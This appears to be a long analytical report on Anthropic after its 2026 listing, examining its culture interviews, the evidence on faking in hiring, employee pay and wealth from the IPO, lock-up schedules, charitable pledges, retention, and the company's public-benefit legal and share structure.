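It is too soon to expect much difference. Amodei gives one talk a fortnight, so he can have given only one or two between the listing and 5 December. Companies also tend to stay guarded for about 25 days after an IPO, while dealers must still give buyers the prospectus. For Anthropic, that period lasts until mid-December. A harder test will come in January, when the quarter has ended but Anthropic has not yet published its results. Amodei will then have a good idea of the figures, and so may some of the people asking him questions. If staff start to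 hear about new models and deals only when the public does, the DVQ will have lost much of its value as a source of news.

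## Hiring people for their motives

Amodei can be frank with thousands of employees only if he trusts them, and Anthropic tries to establish that trust before making anyone an offer. Every candidate has a "culture interview", which tests values and motives rather than technical skill. The best-known question is how the candidate would feel if Anthropic one day gave up developing AI because it was too dangerous, and its shares became worthless as a result. The question reached a wide public in August 2026, when an applicant described it to Axios.

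### How the interview works

Candidates face up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and The Decoder reports that failing the culture interview all but ends their chances. An employee nominated for the task conducts that interview. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese account of the process, the employee may come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round.

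The questions grow more personal as the conversation goes on. Interviewers often ask about an ethical dilemma the candidate has faced at work, then keep asking why the candidate acted that way. Exponent, which coaches candidates, warns that a single question can lead to several minutes of probing. Applicants told Bloomberg that the experience was more like therapy than a job interview.

Anthropic bans the use of AI in live interviews unless it tells candidates otherwise. In 2025 it also barred AI from written applications, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to assess people's "genuine interest and motivations". Candidates can still rehearse their interview answers with a chatbot beforehand.

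Some applicants told Axios that the stock question was about a crash to zero, while others recalled a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee explained that Anthropic suggests questions to interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Daniela Amodei has said that the company has held culture interviews "since day one", but two former employees said the stock question was added later. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website where people discuss their employers, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

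One candidate wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. They wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they added.

This is one anonymous person's impression, but it shows that the question is ambiguous. Anthropic presumably needs to know what employees would do if it gave up a profitable plan, but the question is about how they would feel. Someone could be miserable about losing a fortune and still support the decision. A candidate who claims not to mind at all is either unusually detached or not being candid.

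### Whether the question can sort people

A question about motives screens out the wrong people only if they find the right answer hard to give. Candidates can easily guess that they should say the mission comes first, and they give up nothing by saying it. Anthropic's careers page mentions the mission six times, and anyone has been able to read the question in the news since August.

Someone who mainly wants the money can therefore pass unless they are unwilling to lie or can't keep up the story when the interviewer presses them. The candidate on Blind admitted to caring about the stock and seems to have been marked down for it, whereas a candidate who hid the same motives well would have pleased the interviewer. If that is typical, the question screens out honest people who care about money and lets in dishonest ones, whom Amodei should least want in the audience for an unfiltered talk.

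The share of mission-driven people among those who pass the interview depends heavily on how many other candidates pass. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people apply, half of them driven by the mission, and the interview passes 90% of those and 30% of the others. Then 450 mission-driven candidates and 150 others pass, so 75% of those who pass have the motive Anthropic wants. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 80%, 400 of them pass and the mission-driven share drops to 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected from choosing applicants at random.

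| Invented case, per 1,000 applicants | Mission-driven who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven share of those who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half are mission-driven, nobody has coaching | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| Half are mission-driven, the others have coaching | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| A fifth are mission-driven, nobody has coaching | 180 | 240 | 43% |

The last row shows that a change in who applies can do more damage than coaching. The interview is exactly as good there as in the first row, but fewer of the applicants are the right people. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this, because each rise in its value makes it more attractive to people who want to be rich. It also needs a wider range of staff than it used to. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that in August the company was advertising about 90 jobs in sales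 and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Salespeople are less likely than researchers to have spent years thinking about AI safety before they applied, though they can believe in the mission just as sincerely.

Some candidates do buy interview coaching, though nobody has published figures on how well it works. Bloomberg put average spending on private coaching at $4,600, presumably among those who buy any. Aline Lerner, who founded the interview preparation company Interviewing.io, defended the price by saying that a successful candidate's salary might rise by $200,000. On these figures, coaching would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points. Lerner has a financial interest in coaching, and some of the money goes on mock technical interviews, which have nothing to do with motives. Mission-driven candidates buy coaching too, since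 they also want the job.

Julia Levashina and Michael Campion found in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007) that more than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they surveyed had faked to some degree. Much of this was mild exaggeration, but between 28% and 75% admitted to behaviour closer to lying, depending on the type. Those who faked more were also more likely to get a second interview or an offer. Interviewers are unlikely to catch them by instinct. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

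Levashina and Campion also found in an experiment that interviewees faked less when asked what they had done in the past than when asked what they would do in an imagined situation. By that measure, asking about a real moral quandary is a better test than asking about an imaginary stock crash. But follow-up questions, which Anthropic's interviewers use heavily, increased faking, perhaps because interviewees could infer from them what the interviewer wanted to hear. The subjects were students, and a skilled interviewer may do better, so Anthropic has reason to check its method but not to abandon it.

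A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone and score them the same way, predict job performance much better than unstructured ones. The correlations were 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The head of a hiring-test company applied these figures to Anthropic in The State of AI. A fully scripted interview is fairer and easier to evaluate, but it's also easier to leak and to coach candidates for. Anthropic could keep a large stock of questions about past conduct and score every answer against the same written standard. That would preserve most of the benefit of structure without letting candidates prepare for one famous question.

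### Better evidence of motive

Past choices are harder to fake than opinions, because the candidate had to give something up to make them. Someone who worked on AI safety when it was an obscure and badly paid field, or who left a good job over a matter of principle, has given evidence of their motives that interview coaching can't supply. References can confirm these choices. Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026) reported that, shortly before the IPO, Amodei said Anthropic gives cultural fit as much weight as technical skill and prefers people with small egos who work well in teams and care about the public good. References can help assess these qualities too, since former colleagues know far more about a person's ego than an interviewer can learn in an hour.

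Evidence of sacrifice has become harder to find as Anthropic has succeeded. People who joined in 2021, when the company had no revenue, accepted a real chance that their shares would be worthless. Peter Bailis gave up his position as chief technology officer of Workday, a business software company, to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic in 2025. This suggests that status wasn't his main concern, but it is weaker evidence about money, since Anthropic's shares have risen enormously since then. A new employee in December 2026 takes one of the best-paid jobs in the industry and gets shares with a public market price.

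The best remaining evidence of someone's motives is that theyaturned down a better offer or gave money away. Anthropic matches employees' donations of their equity one for one, up to 25% of a grant, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*. An irrevocable pledge is better evidence than a good answer about a stock crash because the employee gives up money by making it. But employees pledge after they join, so the pledge can't help Anthropic decide whether to hire them. If Anthropic asked candidates for a pledge, many who cared only about money would gladly agree in order to get the job.

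Judging people by what they have given up is also unfair to those who had nothing to spare. A candidate with debts or a family to support may care about the mission as much as one with savings, but never have been able to afford a pay cut. To be fair, interviewers would have to ask what choices each candidate had.

### What hiring for fit achieves

Testing people's motives is worth little unless shared values make a difference at work. Amy Kristof-Brown, Ryan Zimmerman and Erin Johnson combined 172 studies of fit in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (2005). People whose values matched their organisation's were considerably more satisfied and committed, and less inclined to leave, but the correlation with overall job performance was only 0.07. Hiring for fit is therefore a sensible way to get loyal employees, but it does little to identify capable ones, which supports Anthropic's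 decision to test values and ability separately. Many of the studies asked people to judge their own fit, and happy employees may be more likely to say they fit in.

From 1994, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, led by James Baron and Michael Hannan, studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Each firm was no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees when the team selected it. The team asked founders what employment model they had in mind at the start, asked the current chief executives what model they had in mind now, and tracked what happened to the firms until June 2001. The sample covered 177 independent companies, in fields from computing to biotechnology, and the team had full answers for 156.

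In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) sorted the founders' answers by what would attach people to the firm, how the firm would choose them and how it would control their work. Five combinations stood out.

| Founder's model | What attaches staff | Basis for hiring | Main form of control | Firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | interesting work | skills | peers and culture | 49 |
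| Star | interesting work | potential | professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | a sense of belonging | cultural fit | peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | interesting work | skills | formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | money | skills | direct oversight | 5 |
| Mixed | varied | varied | varied | 70 |

The commitment model is the closest to what Amodei describes. None of the 11 firms founded on it failed, while 28 of the 154 firms in the survival analysis did. At any given time, a commitment firm that was still private was also about three times as likely to go public as a comparable firm founded on the engineering model. This was surprising because, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* notes, people usually associated the commitment model with large companies in stable industries.

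Eleven firms is a very small group, though. If the founder's model had made no difference, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that none of the 11 was among the 28 failures. The IPO result is statistically firmer, but it matters less to Anthropic now that its IPO is over. After going public, commitment firms showed no advantage. Their market value grew slightly more slowly than that of engineering firms, though the difference could easily be chance, and the star firms grew fastest.

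Firms that changed the founder's model had about three times the risk of failure of firms that kept it, even after the researchers allowed for industry, revenue and venture funding. Hiring an outside chief executive had no appreciable effect on survival. Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, changing the model without hiring an outside chief executive was associated with growth in market value about 5% a month slower. Over three years that compounds to a gap of nearly six times, which is a large difference to infer from so few companies during the dot-com boom and crash.

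Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that more employees left after a company changed its organizational model. The departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff, which the researchers attributed to disenchantment. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be early employees leaving because the company no longer resembled the one they had joined.

Four of the 11 commitment firms had moved to a mixed model by the time of the interviews, and none of those failed either, so the link between change and failure comes entirely from firms founded on other models. The study therefore doesn't show that Anthropic must never change how it hires. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, sometimes when investors pressed them during a financial squeeze. Firms in that position were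 already in danger before they changed.

Anthropic also fits the commitment category imperfectly. In the Stanford interviews, cultural fit meant how well a newcomer would get on with colleagues, whereas Anthropic asks about beliefs and conscience. It also tests technical skill rigorously and pays extremely well, so Baron and Hannan might have classed it as mixed. Its size further sets it apart from the small firms of the 1990s. Hannan recognized that larger companies tend to work better with more formal control, but that moving to it from a commitment model is dangerous. Anthropic tries to put off that change by using its culture interview to choose people who need less control.

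### The danger of agreement

Hiring for shared motives can fill a company with people who think alike. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described the process in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People are attracted to organisations that resemble them, organisations select people who fit, and those who don't fit leave, so the staff grow more similar over time. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera described how selection can go wrong, based on 120 interviews with people who hired for elite banks, law firms and consultancies. When judging fit, they often favoured candidates who shared their hobbies and background, sometimes over candidates with better skills.

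Some outsiders think this has already happened at Anthropic. Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that researchers have called its staff "cultish" and names recruiting as one of the less discussed reasons. A rejected candidate claimed online that their support for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, had counted against them. Anthropic's feedback asked the candidate to "reflect" and perhaps get in touch again later, according to Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the rejection, and one disappointed applicant is weak evidence about a company that has hired thousands.

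Anthropic says it wants people who share its purpose and argue about everything else. Its hiring process includes some protection against conformity. Huxiu reports that interviewers test whether candidates can challenge the company, and that a well-reasoned challenge earns a much better score. Sincere people who disagree about methods can work in the same company, and that company would probably be better at spotting its own mistakes than one whose employees mainly wanted the share price to rise.

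But Huxiu also reports that candidates who discuss only the everyday risks of AI products, and not the fundamental dangers, rarely pass. This means the interview tests beliefs as well as motives. Someone might care deeply about the public, accept a pay cut to serve it, and still think that fears of human extinction are exaggerated. Anthropic would gain more from that person's dissent than from another critic who already agrees with Amodei about what matters most. Such a hire is less likely because a single sceptical interviewer can veto it. Anthropic could check whether it is rejecting people for their opinions by tracking how often candidates with unorthodox views about AI risk pass, and whether the interviewers who reject them cite character or opinion.

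### Telling rivals why they lost

Amodei also uses new hires to influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates have done so.

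Fore quotes a more elaborate version that Amodei described at a conference in 2024. New hires were to write a document listing their reasons and send it to the competitor. Amodei said that after about five of these, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing.

The request is part of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be more responsible because customers and talented staff reward it. This is plausible because AI companies fight hard over a small number of researchers, and a recruiter who keeps losing them for the same reason will want to fix it. Huxiu reports that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. For Google DeepMind, the figure was 11 times. Those ratios match a 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire, so they predate most of Anthropic's recent growth. They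 give rivals a reason to listen, though they don't show why the engineers moved.

Amodei offers no evidence that the letters changed anything. He names no rival that responded to them, and "X" could be almost any practice. The best candidate is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Anthropic released it in September 2023, OpenAI released a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That order fits his story, but the British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, which would have pushed rivals in the same direction whether or not recruits said anything.

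The reasons new hires give are not ideal evidence either. Their future chief executive has just asked them to give a particular kind of reason, and "I admired your competitor's safety work" is a more polite way to decline a job than "they offered me more". A rival that knows what Anthropic pays may therefore give the letter less weight. Employees at the rival company could provide better evidence if they described a practice their managers adopted after losing recruits because the company lacked it.

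A newer practice may be a clearer test. This autumn Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry. If rivals do only what the accord calls for, politics will be the simpler explanation. Amodei's account will look much stronger if they compete to give evaluators more access than the accord calls for and mention that access when they recruit.

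## Paying staff and handling sudden wealth

Anthropic has to pay enough to hire people whom much richer companies also want, but higher pay makes it more appealing to people who mainly want money. Amodei reportedly worries about recruits who come for the money and, according to Fore, also about keeping staff who are committed to the mission. Employees who own stock have to weigh it against the mission for years, while a candidate can answer the question about worthless stock in a few minutes.

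### Salaries and rivals' offers

In August Anthropic's job listings offered staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Fore. By 1 November the advertised range was $350,000 to $850,000. The minimum had risen by 9% and the maximum had more than doubled, though the two listings may not be for quite the same job. Neither range includes equity, which has been worth far more than salary to many employees.

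Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that competition to hire and keep qualified people "is exceptionally intense and has escalated significantly in recent periods". Technology companies nearly always include such a warning, but in this case the salaries support it.

Meta's recruiting tested Anthropic's pay policy in the summer of 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for a new AI laboratory with packages reported to exceed $100 million. Amodei explained his response to Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast* that July. He had told staff on Slack that Anthropic would not respond to the offers individually. The company assigns each recruit a level and does not negotiate it, so that pay doesn't depend on how hard someone bargains. If Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard" and hits your name, Amodei said, you should not earn ten times as much as an equally talented colleague. He thought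 panicking and treating people unfairly would harm Anthropic more than losing a few employees.

A good practical argument for this policy is that matching outside offers encourages staff to seek them. But fixed levels underpay anyone whose work is worth several times a colleague's, and the policy only works if most of those people stay anyway.

Most of the Anthropic employees Meta tried to hire seem to have stayed. Of the first 11 recruits Zuckerberg named in June 2025, seven had worked at OpenAI and one, Joel Pobar, came from Anthropic. OpenAI was much larger, so the gap is less striking than it looks. Amodei credited the mission, and said Meta was trying to buy something that money can't buy. Staying also turned out to be very profitable. An employee with $5 million of equity at the $61.5 billion valuation of March 2025 would have had roughly $120 million at the IPO price, before allowing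 for new shares issued since. Employees had reasons of both loyalty and self-interest to stay, so the refusals are weak evidence of which one mattered.

The founders apply the fairness principle to themselves. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes a philosophy of "internal pay parity" among the seven that extends to their stock options. Equal holdings remove an obvious cause of resentment among the founders but don't narrow the wealth gap between them and everybody else.

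### What the average stake means

Fore reported that, at the $83 offer price, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million and an estimated 598 people other than the founders had over $100 million each. An earlier article by Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the number with over $100 million at 400 or more. Even 400 would equal the number at SpaceX, which has a much larger workforce and went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

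Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a combined $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of $43.8 million each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites figures from Anthropic's filings of around 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the average option was worth $80.09, because the holder has to pay the exercise price. The options were therefore worth $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion, which together come close to Compton's total.

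The $232 billion total and the headcount of 5,300 cover different people. Cameron writes of "current and former employees", so the total includes options held by people who have left. It may also include the founders' own options. It omits shares that employees already own outright, but counts awards that people have not yet earned. The total is also before tax, which at California's top rates can take about half of a stock unit's value.

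Even an accurate average would be misleading, because the wealth is so unevenly spread. Cameron cites a model by Hill.com in which up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, including 600 with more than $100 million. In a company of 5,300, the median employee ranks 2,650th, just inside the group above $10 million. On these estimates, the typical stake was around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, and it was lower still if the 2,800 include people who have left. The 2,500 employees outside that group could have held at most $25 billion together, which leaves nearly 90% of Compton's total for the rest.

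Recent hires are in a different position. The average exercise price of $2.91 means that Anthropic granted most of those options when its shares were worth a small fraction of $83. The table shows what a hypothetical grant worth $1 million on the day an employee received it would be worth at the offer price. It ignores the shares Anthropic has issued since each grant date, so it somewhat overstates the value of older grants.

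| Date of a $1 million grant | Value of the company then | Value of the grant at the offer price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $24 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $3.9 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $1.5 million |
| November 2026, at the IPO | $1.49 trillion | $1 million |

More than half of the staff joined after February 2026. Depending on the month they joined, they gained a lot from the IPO or nothing, and few of them can have become as rich as the headlines implied.

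Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, reports that staff gained $430 billion "overnight". That is about $200 billion more than Compton's figure. Gerut gave the same amount, about $200 billion, for the seven co-founders, so Fore's total probably includes them. Most of the gain also came before the IPO, since the May funding round had already valued the company at about two-thirds of its IPO value.

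### When staff can sell

Vesting means that employees earn their equity by staying. A typical Silicon Valley grant vests over four years, often with nothing until the end of the first year, when a quarter vests at once. A lock-up is a separate agreement not to sell shares, including vested ones, for a time after an IPO. Someone who resigns loses unvested equity but keeps vested shares under the same lock-up, so of the two, only vesting gives employees a reason to stay.

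Most lock-ups last about six months and end all at once. Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes these stages, based on the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares released (maximum) | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million | 618 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 921 million |
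| 19 January | 353 million | 1.27 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | 1.63 billion |
| Second full trading day after annual results | 1.7 billion | about 3.3 billion |

More batches are released after each set of results, roughly every two weeks, until none are locked up about a year from now. The November release was for current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Later releases also include non-voting Class N stock, which belongs mainly to business partners such as Google, so the table does not show how much employees alone can sell.

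In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was working on a plan to let existing holders sell in the offering, along with longer lock-ups than usual. In the end, the founders sold in the offering at $83 less the banks' fee, and other insiders could sell on the market the next day. Anyone who sold at that day's opening or closing price got more per share than Amodei. The 315 million shares were worth $30.6 billion at the closing price, though the trading figures don't show how many of them were sold.

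Early selling is good for employees who would otherwise have nearly everything they own in their employer's stock. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* gives the example of Cerebras, an AI chipmaker whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, which hurt staff who had held on. The staged schedule also avoids a single day on which everyone becomes free to sell and starts thinking about what to do next. But it creates a year of smaller distractions. Staff will face and discuss a new decision about selling every few weeks this winter.

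### Promises to give the money away

All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Fore describes the promise as 80% of their equity, but the difference is small because nearly all their wealth is Anthropic stock. If they together hold $200 billion, as Gerut estimates, they would give away about $160 billion. Amodei, whose net worth now exceeds $25 billion, would keep about $5 billion.

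Amodei also wrote that employees had individually pledged to charity shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had committed to match. The company now matches donations one for one on up to a quarter of an employee's share grant, but job advertisements from 2023 offered three for one on up to half. An early employee with 100 shares who gave the maximum of 50 would have sent 200 to charity, including 150 from the company, while a newer employee who gives the maximum of 25 sends 50.

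The early employees were also more likely to want to give. Nolan says many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good with its money and time. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (October 2026), former employee Ivan Vendrov recalls a recruiter asking about a pledge of two-thirds. This is one person's memory, years later, but it suggests that giving came up in early conversations about joining, when nobody could be sure the shares would be worth anything. It does not establish that a pledge was ever a condition of the job.

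These promises differ a great deal in how firmly they bind:

- A completed gift is final. Many wealthy Americans give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can't take the shares back, but can leave them there for years without any working charity receiving a dollar.
- A signed pledge to give particular shares may be enforceable as a contract, depending on its wording and on whether a charity or the company acted in reliance on it. Staff pledges under the matching scheme are the likeliest to be of this kind.
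- A public statement of intent, with no named recipient or date, normally gives nobody the right to sue. The founders' 80% promise, as they have described it in public, looks like this.

The founders would badly damage their reputations if they broke their word, and those reputations matter to the business. But they could delay for decades without clearly breaking it. The $2 billion of stock they sold in the IPO gives them an early chance to show their intentions, and published totals of completed gifts would be much better evidence than another announcement.

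Pledges also don't fully free people from caring about the share price. If someone plans to give $80 million to malaria prevention or AI safety research, a safe decision that halved Anthropic's value would halve the gift too. That person has a generous reason to want the price to stay high, and may find it easier to act on than greed.

### Rich staff who leave

Employees who no longer need a salary may stop working, but research on lottery winners suggests this effect is smaller than most people would guess. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017) that Swedish winners cut their annual earnings by about 1% of the prize. A crude extrapolation to a $10 million stake gives a cut of about $100,000 a year, less than a third of a senior engineer's base salary. However, the prizes were mostly far smaller than that,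 and few winners had a rival company offering to finance their next project.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is closer to the case. Bernstein, then at Stanford, compared American companies that had all filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, of which 1,488 completed it and 323 withdrew. He limited the comparison to companies that had filed because those that go public differ in many other ways from those that don't. Withdrawal might still be a sign of weakness, so he used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing as a roughly random influence on which companies stayed private. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

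Going public reduced the quality of the companies' patents by around 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents they produced. Inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less influential work than before. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

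Wealth is only one possible cause of those departures. Bernstein also found signs that pressure from the stock market made managers more cautious, since quality fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and was harder to dismiss. That is mildly encouraging for Anthropic, where Amodei's sister is the chair and the founders control half the votes. Patents are also a poor measure of an AI laboratory's work, and the companies in the sample were tiny by comparison. Still, the finding about replacements should worry Amodei more than it would most chief executives. If the people leaving are the ones who absorbed the culture when the company was small, a talented newcomer replaces only part of what they knew.

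Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of an exodus on the day trading began, but none was visible by 5 December. The best-known departure is that of Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) relays a report, first posted by an X account that tracks such moves, that he was moving to OpenAI. Shihipar had announced his departure before the listing, although the headline describes Anthropic as "losing blood" straight after it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the IPO, had resigned in September over safety.

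Two weeks is too short to learn much. Most staff had been able to sell only a tenth of their holdings, and people who plan to leave often wait for a vesting date or the new year. Resignations between February and the summer will be more informative, especially among the roughly 600 employees who already have enough money to retire.

### Unhappy staff who stay

Unvested equity can keep people in a job they have stopped believing in. For example, an employee might have joined in February 2026 with a $1 million grant that is now worth $3.9 million at the offer price. On a typical schedule, none of it vests until February 2027, when she gets almost $1 million, with a similar amount in each of the next three years. If she concludes this December that Anthropic is no longer serious about its mission, she would give up almost $1 million by quitting then instead of waiting until February.

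In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Sevinc Aldatmaz, Paige Ouimet and Edward Van Wesep found that when companies gave a large grant of options to most of their staff, turnover fell, then rose in the third year by about as much as it had fallen in total, so the options had mostly delayed departures. A low resignation rate at Anthropic over the next year or two would therefore be weak evidence of a healthy culture, because the equity would keep resignations low anyway.

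The harm in the meantime depends on what such people do. Some will put in less effort. Others will work well but keep their objections to themselves, because an argument with a senior colleague now puts millions at risk. That silence is a problem for a company that relies on staff to challenge its chief executive. Both groups may also interview candidates and train newcomers, who will pick up their attitude.

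Anthropic could reduce the financial pressure to stay by vesting shares sooner. OpenAI did something like this in December 2025, when it dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before any equity vested. But good employees would then give up less by leaving, and the prospectus suggests that Anthropic worries more about losing them than about pressuring them to stay. A narrower measure would let employees who resign over safety keep part of their next instalment of shares. Some would invent a safety objection to collect it, so someone independent would have to judge each case, but the policy would put money behind the claim that the mission comes first.

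### Early and late hires

Amodei objected to Meta's offers because they would pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague at the next desk. The rise in Anthropic's share price has since created an even larger gap among its own staff. In the earlier table, the employee who joined in March 2025 has 24 times as much as the one who joined at the IPO, for a grant of the same initial value and perhaps the same work. Fixed levels can make grants equal on the day people receive them, but can't control the share price afterwards.

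The earliest employees took the greatest risk, which justifies a large gap between them and the latest hires. A gap between someone who joined in March 2025 and someone who joined in March 2026 is harder to justify, because the company was already famous when both joined.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky connects short tenure with unequal gains from the stock and sees both as questions for the culture. He gives an argument but no evidence of resentment at Anthropic. There is better evidence from elsewhere that such gaps hurt. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of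 job became less satisfied and more likely to look for another post, while higher earners became no more satisfied.

The gaps in wealth among Anthropic's staff run to tens of millions of dollars, compared with thousands for the salaries on that website. Staff can also make a decent guess at a colleague's wealth from their start date and grade. But a new recruit on $350,000 a year with $1 million in shares is well off, and may see the fortunes of early employees as luck rather than an insult. People tend to resent unfairness more than inequality, so Amodei may be able to limit resentment by explaining how pay is set.

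Money also changes what it is like to work together. A researcher with $100 million can speak bluntly, refuse a tedious project or resign on principle with less financial risk than a colleague with a mortgage and an unvested grant. If the share price fell to half the offer price, the March 2025 grant would still be worth $12 million, while the November recruit's would have shrunk to $500,000. The two employees could then hear the same talk about sacrificing profit for safety and have very different ideas of who would be making the sacrifice.

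## Fixing the mission in the company's legal structure

Shareholders in a listed company can normally vote out directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Anthropic designed its IPO to prevent that. It remained a public benefit corporation, let outside trustees keep the power to elect most of the board, and gave the seven co-founders just over half the votes on most other matters.

### What the law asks of directors

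Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law expects the directors of an ordinary company to work for its shareholders, even when they want to protect its culture. In 2010 the founders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, told a Delaware court that they had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's culture of public service. The judge struck down the defence, holding that a for-profit company could not openly pursue a policy of giving up its shareholders' financial value.

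Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests against wider interests. If they held back a profitable model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a shareholder could not win a lawsuit just by showing that the decision lost money.

But directors who released the model would probably win in court too. A Delaware court accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. The law therefore allows Anthropic to put its mission first, but will rarely require it to.

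Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 offer price, 2% of Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which is about 24,100 shares. Anthropic's staff hold enough equity that thousands of employees could qualify once they own their shares outright. Someone harmed by Claude could sue under other laws but could not ask a court to make the directors weigh the public interest differently.

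Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop its public benefit status through an ordinary amendment to its charter, the company's founding legal document. The board proposes the amendment, and a majority of the shareholders' votes approves it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The mission's legal protection therefore depends mostly on who elects the board and who holds the votes.

### Who holds which shares

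Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the public, founders, staff and other investors | one per share, together 49.9% on general matters | yes |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires them | same as Class A |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects and removes a majority of the board | none |
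| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters only | none |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, before the listing. The trust initially had the right to elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold enough votes to decide the result.

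The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that they must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, so the founders hear about new trustees early, but the notice requirement does not let the committee block an appointment.

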